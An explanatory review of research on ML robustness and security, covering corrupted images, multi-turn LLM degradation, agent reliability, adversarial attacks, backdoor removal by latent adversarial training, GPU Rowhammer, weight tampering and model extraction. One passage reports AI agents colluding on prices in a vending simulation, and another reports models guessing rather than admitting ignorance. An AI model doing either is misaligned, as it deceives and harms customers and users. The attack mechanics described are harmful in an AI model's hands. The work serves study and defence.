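Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to the standard ImageNet test photographs, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. They tested image classifiers that had learned only from undamaged photographs. Some kinds of damage are harder to handle than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. A score of 100 means the network made as many errors as AlexNet.

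By this measure, networks had improved. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of the undamaged photographs and ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, only 23.9%. On the damaged photographs ResNet-50 scored 76.7. But a network that makes fewer errors everywhere will also make fewer on damaged images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated a second score that counts only the errors the damage added:

(errors on damaged images − errors on undamaged images) ÷ (the same difference for AlexNet)

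Here ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Much gentler changes also caused trouble. When a photograph's size changed a little at a time, the smaller ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that a network can use any feature that predicts the label in its training photographs, including fine texture. Noise and blur destroy texture but leave an object's shape visible to a person. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 that had also trained on photographs repainted in other visual styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the label. Its error score on damaged images was 69.3, compared with 76.7 without the repainted photographs. Larger networks also did better. ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2 overall and 80.1 for added errors, so it gained robustness as well as general accuracy.

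Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance across types of image damage, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, but their ImageNet-C test gives all 15 of its types equal weight, so its scores are not failure rates for any actual camera. They also ask developers not to train on the 15 types, because that would make a model look more robust than it is. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that the test understates robustness in many applications, because it assumes the model has no information about the damage even after processing many damaged images. A car driving through fog, for example, records thousands of foggy frames in a row, and its software could adapt to them.

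### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour in use

Two models can perform equally well on the same test and still behave differently when conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 fifty times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They did much the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on far more images. The table gives the average accuracy across copies of each network, with the standard deviation in brackets. The three kinds of image damage come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity, and ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

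| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on undamaged photographs. On pixelated photographs, their scores varied 24 times as much, which would typically mean a gap of about ten percentage points between the best and worst of 50 copies. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the damaged images.

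D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Training selects a model that does well on data like the training data, and a great many models do. Some of them use features that survive pixelation and others don't, but training doesn't favor either kind, so which one it produces is a matter of chance. This differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. In one case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink was useful for classifying those images, so training would have favored using it in any copy of the model.

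D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies of the model differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test indicated that sampling noise was unlikely to explain the difference. A similar result for skin conditions was weaker, and they call it exploratory.

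BiT, a larger model, was far more accurate on every kind of damaged image. Its copies agreed more closely on pixelated images, but the spread between them more than doubled on images with altered contrast. A clinic that has checked one copy of a model on its own cameras therefore has to check again after the developer retrains it, even if the developer's test score is identical.

### Instructions spread over several messages

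People often give a chat service part of a request and add the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects language models. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six tasks, such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. One problem concerns a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while some of them melt. In the split version, the user first asks only how long he needs to get ready, then gives the numbers one message at a time. A second language model played the user.

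Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. When the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages, performance was on average 39% lower than when it arrived all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries. Performance dropped even though the models could make several attempts, since a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. Splitting it across just two messages was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested on this point.

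Laban and colleagues also measured what a model can do separately from how dependably it does it. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs on the same instruction.

The models tended to propose a full answer before they had all the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer even when later messages contradicted it. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better. Their responses were 33% longer on average, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions. Minimizing the randomness of word choice cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with complete instructions, but left it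 at about 30 points in conversation. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for the complete instruction, but in real use nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis, attributing the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants rather than to a lack of capability. The two accounts partly agree, since Laban and colleagues also found that aptitude fell much less than reliability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, removed most of the gap in small models (3 to 14 billion weights) by training them to respond to a divided instruction as they would to a complete one. The models recovered 92–100% of their single-message performance. The researchers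 also reported that even the leading models of the time still had the gap.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated conversations do not represent real ones. They expect the drop to be larger in real conversations, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply all the facts. That is plausible, but real users can also object to a wrong answer, whereas the simulated user mostly supplied the next fact.

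### Small errors over many steps

An agent that carries out a long task has many chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects one. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. For 500 steps it is below 1%.

Error recovery greatly raises the chance of success in this model. If the agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 61%. If it repairs 90%, the chance rises to 90%. Repairing 90% also lets the agent attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success as without repair, so the chance doesn't fall to 37% until the task reaches 1,000 steps.

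The success rate also depends on whether errors are independent. If half of all tasks contain no difficult steps and the other half have steps that succeed 98% of the time, the average is still 99% per step. But 57% of 100-step tasks succeed, more than if every step had a 99% chance, because the errors are concentrated in tasks that would probably have failed anyway. Laban and colleagues observed a different kind of dependence, in which one wrong answer leads to more, and this hurts the agent. The extra errors make no difference to a run that has already failed, but a model that builds on its own mistakes is less likely to repair them.

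Coding agents can do most of the work on a task and still fail to solve it. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports the share of 30 tasks that each model fully solved and how close its runs came, on average, to a complete solution. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the tasks and averaged 82% completion. In November, Android Developers reported 40% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If a solved task counts as 100% complete, the failed runs averaged about 75% completion for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Small errors spoiling long tasks could explain this, but so could tasks that each contain one very hard requirement. The results are also imprecise because there were only 30 tasks, and the range for Claude Sonnet 5.5's solve rate is 24% to 56%.

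### Consistency across repeated runs

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on eight of them and always fails on the other two, so both average 80%. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times on any given task, while the second does so on eight of the ten. Users of the second agent can also learn which two tasks not to give it.

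*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses this kind of measure, the probability that a chosen number of runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It separates three possible causes of variation between runs: randomness in the model's word choice and the computer environment, ambiguity in the instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chooses. This distinction is useful because clearer instructions can fix ambiguity but not, for example, a web page that loads too slowly.

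An agent that always succeeds may still behave inconsistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, takes the same actions in the same order, and keeps its running costs stable. An agent that reaches the right answer by a new route each time is harder to audit, and some of those routes may fail in ways that nobody has tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers set minimum results before the runs begin and report each measure separately. In a single combined score, a high success rate could make up for a broken rule.

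### Running a vending machine for a year

AI agents can fail at long tasks even when every step is easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test from the AI testing company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods. Because the individual jobs stay simple throughout, the decline suggests that the agents had trouble keeping track of a long task.

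Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer, more demanding version in which the agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with delays and exploitative suppliers for a simulated year. An agent that made one important decision a day, and was right 99% of the time, would have less than a 3% chance of finishing the year without a mistake. But a business can usually survive one bad order, so the test scores the money at the end instead of counting errors. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, and found that models in late 2025 earned much less, although they were getting better at staying coherent.

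*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported a contest in which three models ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which is not comparable with the $63,000 because competitors take customers and push prices down. The models also began to coordinate prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. A test with one agent could not have revealed this behaviour.

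A final balance is also a crude measure for studying failure. The main score in *Vending-Bench 2* averages five runs, so four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing get the same score as five that end with $8,000. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test in which an agent manages vending machines at several sites, links performance to individual sites and the work done there, on the grounds that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

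### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Agents and users can correct only the errors they notice. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the independent model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, measures one common kind of silent failure by asking factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore estimates how often a model guesses when it does not know.

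Rates differ widely between leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

These rates are easy to misread because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. The company also publishes a net score, in effect right answers minus wrong ones, which allows a rough estimate of how each model handles 100 questions. The last column shows how many of the answers a model actually gives users are wrong.

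| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Guessing rate | Wrong, as share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead. Once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm, Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes Claude Fable 5.2. Ordinary tests give developers little reason to consider this harm, since many score both wrong answers and blanks as zero, so even a wild guess can only help. A net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a guess raises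 the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The figures also depend on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15%. A month later, its rate was 4% on a revised set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50%. The large gap between the two models remained after the revision, but neither of Gemini 4 Argon's figures can serve as an estimate of how often it guesses in everyday use, where people also ask many easier questions.

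### From the laboratory to real use, and to the next model

A controlled experiment can show that a weakness exists and what triggers it. Estimating how often the weakness matters also requires knowing how often the trigger occurs. If fog reduces a classifier's accuracy by 40 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points when 1% of the camera's images are foggy, and by 8 points when 20% are, as might happen on a foggy coast. The experiment measures the 40-point drop, but the share of foggy images has to come from records of use. Research on chat logs cited by Laban and colleagues found that incomplete instructions are common. The weakness they trigger is therefore important even without a precise failure rate, although many users will notice a bad answer and start again.

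A more serious objection is that the next model may no longer have a weakness by the time researchers publish it. There is good evidence for this. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Every model in the table above gives at least three right answers for each wrong one, on a question set that is harder for most models. The change can also be sudden. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also answered more questions correctly.

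But the improvement did not continue, and a weakness that one release removes can evidently come back in a later one. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra guessed 50% of the time and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts, which is another kind of silent failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary rather than an experiment, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has great difficulty working out what its user wants, and adds, "We thought those days were behind us".

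The objection therefore applies more to the numbers than to the tests. A failure rate for GPT-4.1 in conversation is now mostly of historical interest, but a developer can run the same 600 divided instructions on every new release. Conversation tests are cheap enough to repeat, since Laban and colleagues spent only about $5,000 on all 15 models. Agents cost much more to test. One pass through the 30 Android tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 71 hours and cost $1,575, so ten passes, enough for a rough measure of consistency, would cost nearly $16,000 for one model.

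## Experiments on attacks that make systems give wrong outputs

Fog and motion blur damage a photograph regardless of which classifier will process it, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. Most of the many defences researchers have built work fairly well against the attacks they were designed for, but unforeseen attacks are much harder to defend against.

### How tiny changes add up

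An adversarial example can look identical to the original image. The simplest kind of classifier is enough to show why. It multiplies each input value x by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a photograph of a dog scores +5. An attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale, and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but together they lower it by

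150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The score falls to −0.9 and the classifier outputs "cat", although nobody could see the change to the input. If the input had only 100 values, the same attack would lower the score by 0.004.

If the attacker moved each value up or down at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.015. Tests with random noise would therefore almost never expose the weakness.

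Over such short distances, a deep network behaves roughly as if it were linear. An attacker can work out which way to move each input value by using the same mathematics as training. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight or input value changes. Developers use the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, while attackers use it to adjust the input so that the loss increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and showed that a single step is often enough to cause a wrong output. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

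Researchers usually limit the change in one of two ways. The L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, and the L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, using the same measure as randomized smoothing.

### Training a network on attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current network, takes the altered images with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies them correctly. The aim is to find the weights that minimise

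the sum, over all training images, of the largest loss that any permitted change can cause

Adversarial training makes a model more accurate against the changes an attacker is permitted to make, but less accurate on unaltered images. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, but none when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. After adversarial training, it classifies 38.9% correctly under that attack and 54.5% of the unaltered photographs.

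The protection is narrow because the training minimises error only on the permitted changes. Warping a picture slightly or adding snowflakes changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255, the limit in this training, so the training does not optimise the network to handle either. The network can also learn to rely on peculiarities of the one distortion used in training.

An earlier version of the same work, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), also titled *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, has good evidence of this. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using eight types of attack at various strengths, and tested them against types they had not trained on. A score of 100 meant that a network did as well as networks trained specifically against the attack in question. A network trained against changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in each pixel value scored 72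 against that type of attack and averaged 42 against six other types. A network trained against changes of up to 32 levels scored 88 against the same type but averaged only 32 against the others. A developer who tested only against the planned attack would therefore have chosen the network that was less robust to the other six.

Adding a second type of attack to the training barely helped. Networks trained on L2 attacks reached an average of 50.7 against the six other types. Training on L2 and L∞ attacks together raised this to 50.9 but took twice the computation. The strength of the test attacks also matters. One network seemed to resist slightly warped images but failed when the warping was stronger.

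### Testing with attacks left out of training

The later version of the benchmark has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and its main score is a network's average accuracy under eight of them. The attacks include snowflakes, coloured polygons, a pattern like wood grain and changes to the compressed form of the image. The attacker has full access to the network and optimises the details of each distortion against it. Kang and colleagues had found that light snow optimised in this way fooled networks more effectively than heavy random snow. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study with human participants to check that the distortions left the images' content intact.

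| Network | Unaltered images | L∞ attack, up to 4/255 | Average of eight unforeseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ attacks | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L∞ attacks | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |

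Adversarial training helped against unforeseen attacks, but much less than against the attack used in training. Accuracy on unforeseen attacks also varied widely around the average. The ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks classified 39.7% of images correctly when the attacker altered the compressed image, but only 0.3% when the attacker added polygons.

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network than ResNet-50, was not trained on attacks and fails completely against the familiar L∞ attack. It still does better against the unforeseen attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, so ranking networks by their accuracy against the L∞ attack can be quite misleading. The best network in the study, DINOv2, learned from a very large collection of images without adversarial training and averaged 27.7% accuracy against the unforeseen attacks.

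Training on more varied images also protects systems and takes fewer resources. Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised ResNet-50's average score on their scale from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, Kaufmann and colleagues combined adversarial training with a similar method called PixMix. This raised accuracy under unforeseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. Protecting against unforeseen attacks therefore does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered images, though it often does. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, describes a defence that penalises a network during training to make it less sensitive to small changes. Increasing the penalty made the network more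 robust to unforeseen attacks but less accurate on unaltered images. The same paper notes that researchers understand little about which other attacks a given defence will protect against.

These attacks are unforeseen only in that the network did not train on them. Researchers invented all of them, and they are new cases of a familiar class in which an attacker follows a gradient to distort an image. As with ImageNet-C, training on the test's distortions would inflate the score. The score also weights the attacks equally, so it does not estimate losses to real attackers, whose methods appear only in records of deployed systems.

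### Attacking the inside of the network

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried to defend networks without having to guess the attack. Each layer of a network turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. Researchers call these internal numbers the network's latent state. They tend to represent more abstract features than pixels do, in a more compact form.

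Let f be the part of the network before a chosen layer and g the part after it. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change δ to an image x that most damages the output g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training instead adds δ to the internal activations f(x), looking for the change that most damages g(f(x) + δ). The hope is that many different attacks distort the same internal features. If the later layers learn to tolerate that distortion, the network should withstand every input that causes it, including inputs nobody has found. Some of the altered activations could never arise from a real input, so part of the training is probably wasted.

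Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several networks, then trained each network further on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the latent state. For the language models, ordinary adversarial training changed the numbers that represent the words, since a gradient cannot adjust words directly. None of the further training included the backdoors' triggers. They then tested the networks on clean data, new types of attack, and inputs that contained the triggers.

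With a ResNet-50, latent training gave the best trade-off at every level of ordinary accuracy. The overall gain, measured by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs, was 68% greater than with ordinary adversarial training, both against 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection and for backdoors triggered by a patch pasted on the image. For backdoors triggered by natural features, it was only 1.5% greater. For a model that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage was about 1%. With the chat model Llama-2-7B, latent training removed backdoors better on one dataset, while ordinary adversarial training removed the same backdoors better on another.

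Some of the training made the models more vulnerable. Most of the saved versions of ResNet-50 from ordinary adversarial training were less robust to the new attacks than the network had been before. Casper and colleagues see no conflict with the gains that Kaufmann and colleagues found, because some of their own runs also improved robustness. But a developer who cannot test against the future attack cannot tell a helpful run from a harmful one. In the language model, all three methods sometimes made a backdoor stronger.

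Latent training also depends heavily on which layer the developer chooses. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the ones that performed well on both ordinary inputs and attacks. A developer facing an unknown attack would lack some of the results needed to make that choice, so the experiments may overstate how well the method works. The image results are promising, but the evidence for language models is thin. The largest model tested had 7 billion weights, and the experiments did not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions.

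### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The game of Go seems to favor the defender much more, because its rules are fixed and the leading programs play far better than any human. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned by playing against itself, so it always trained against an opponent trying to beat it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

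The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the pattern and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

Self-play has much the same limit as adversarial training. It prepares a program for opponents that play as it does, and a copy of KataGo was unlikely to try an odd strategy that loses to competent humans. More games of the usual kind would probably not have revealed the weakness.

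In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences for KataGo. The first was training that KataGo's developers had already given it on hand-built positions based on the ring attack. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with another type, a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

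Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The defenders knew about this class of failure and had trained the programs on many examples of it, but the programs still did not learn to defend against it in general. This suggests that a good list of failure modes may not be enough to make a system robust.

The attackers could practise at length against a copy that never changed. An operator can take away this advantage by limiting queries or updating the model often, which would make it harder to find a strategy that works. These measures wouldn't help much once someone had found a strategy that a person can memorise.

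Published defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to overcome all 12 defences they examined, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Bit flips in graphics memory

While a model runs, its weights sit in a chip's memory, and an attacker who can change them there does not need a specially crafted input to cause wrong outputs. Researchers studying adversarial examples have mostly assumed that the computer runs the network correctly and that the attacker controls only the input.

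Graphics cards, which run most large neural networks, store each bit in memory as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program accesses the same rows often enough, a nearby cell can lose its charge before the next refresh, which flips its bit. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to change.

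The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so e is 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the first of these five digits gives 11001, which is 25, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2¹⁰, or about 1,311, which is 65,536 times its original value. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would have changed the original weight by less than 0.1%.

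Each unit in a network adds up many small products of weights and inputs, so a weight of 1,311 dominates the total. The following layers receive the distorted total, and the error spreads through the whole network, according to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*. Trained weights are nearly always smaller than 2, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it always makes the weight larger. This is only one of a weight's 16 bits, though, and most random flips do little harm.

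In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia graphics card. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* identifies the card as an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, which is widely used for high-performance computing. According to Tom's Hardware, a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. The attacker has to run a program on the same card as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share a card, and get the victim's weights stored in memory that includes a vulnerable cell.

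Nvidia replied in July 2025 that customers should turn on error-correcting memory, which the researchers had found stopped the attack. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check bits with each chunk of data. On these cards, the check bits allow the memory to repair one flipped bit in a chunk and to detect two. If three bits flip, the result can look the same as a single error somewhere else, in which case the memory changes the wrong bit and reports the data as correct.

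Error correction had looked sufficient because GPUHammer caused only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte, so two in the same chunk were very unlikely. In August 2026 the Toronto researchers published a stronger attack, GPUThor, which uses a different pattern of memory accesses to get past a defence built into the memory chips. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000, attacking four sections of memory on each card for 24 hours per section. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off. The lower figure is about 4,500 times GPUHammer's. At this density, some flips fell in the same 16-byte chunk. The researchers found 387 pairs and two triples, with 306 of the pairs and both triples on the A5000.

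They then turned error correction on and attacked one section of an A6000's memory for a day. The memory detected 11 errors that it could not repair, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. One more error went undetected and corrupted the data. With only one such event, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 40 days to more than five a day, assuming these errors occur at random. The experiment does show that an error can get undetected past the protection that Nvidia had recommended a year earlier.

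The researchers also used the attack to take full control of the computer that held the card. Like GPUHammer, GPUThor requires the attacker to run a program on the card, but the program needs no special privileges. The Toronto team advises operators not to share cards between customers, to restrict untrusted programs and to monitor the memory's error counts. Monitoring should work fairly well, because the test produced 11 detected errors for each silent one. The flip rates do not carry over to the many large AI services that run on data-centre chips, because those chips use a different type of memory from the GDDR6 in all four cards.

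### Changing a model after it has loaded

An attacker who controls the host computer can alter the weights much more precisely than Rowhammer allows. A CNN article of 29 October 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), reported on an experiment by the security company Eclypsium. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration.

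Operators can check that a file of weights is genuine before they load it. But once the weights are in memory, they are controlled by the operating system, drivers, firmware (the software built into each device) and management chips. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes each of these as a place where an attacker could interfere, with the host computer the easiest target. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Eclypsium calls the result an "integrity gap" between the file the operator checked and the running model.

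A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The company says that such an attack takes less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that other makers' hardware is also vulnerable. Two independent hardware-security specialists endorsed the findings.

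These changes are in one respect more worrying than GPUHammer's, because an operator would soon notice a model that gets almost everything wrong but might not notice one that is wrong about a single subject. Eclypsium also warns that a coding model could be altered to favour a particular insecure pattern in the programs it writes. Ordinary accuracy tests would be unlikely to reveal either change.

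Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. The reply is partly right, because the attacker first needs a privileged position in the system, which already allows a great deal of other damage. But GPUThor gave an ordinary program full control of the host on one type of card, so operators cannot rely on that requirement to keep attackers out. Nobody has published a demonstration that combines the two attacks. Rechecking the weights while the model runs would catch some alterations, unless the attacker also controls the checking software.

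## Experiments on stealing models

An attacker who can alter a model's weights may also be able to copy them. A thief can also steal a model without breaking into the computer it runs on, because every answer the model gives reveals a little about how it works. The method determines what the thief obtains.

Someone who steals the weights can run the complete model without the owner's filters or monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Reconstructing the weights from the model's answers gives the thief the same or equivalent weights, but researchers have done this in full only for small models. Distillation produces a different model that behaves like the original on the kinds of question the thief asked, and the thief has to supply both the model to train and the computing power.

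### Solving for a small model's weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that extracting a simple model can be a matter of school algebra. Their easiest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. With two inputs, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

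Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

This is a linear equation with three unknowns, so three queries are enough. If a thief sends the inputs (0, 0) and gets back 0.269, the left side is −1, so b = −1. The inputs (1, 0) return 0.731, which converts to +1, so w₁ = 2. The inputs (0, 1) return 0.182, which converts to −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5. The thief can now calculate the model's answer to any query. For (3, 2), the total is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the probability is 0.982.

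With d inputs, there are d + 1 unknowns, so the thief needs d + 1 queries, each of which must add new information. With two inputs, for example, the queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal only b and the sum of the two weights. Random queries almost always work.

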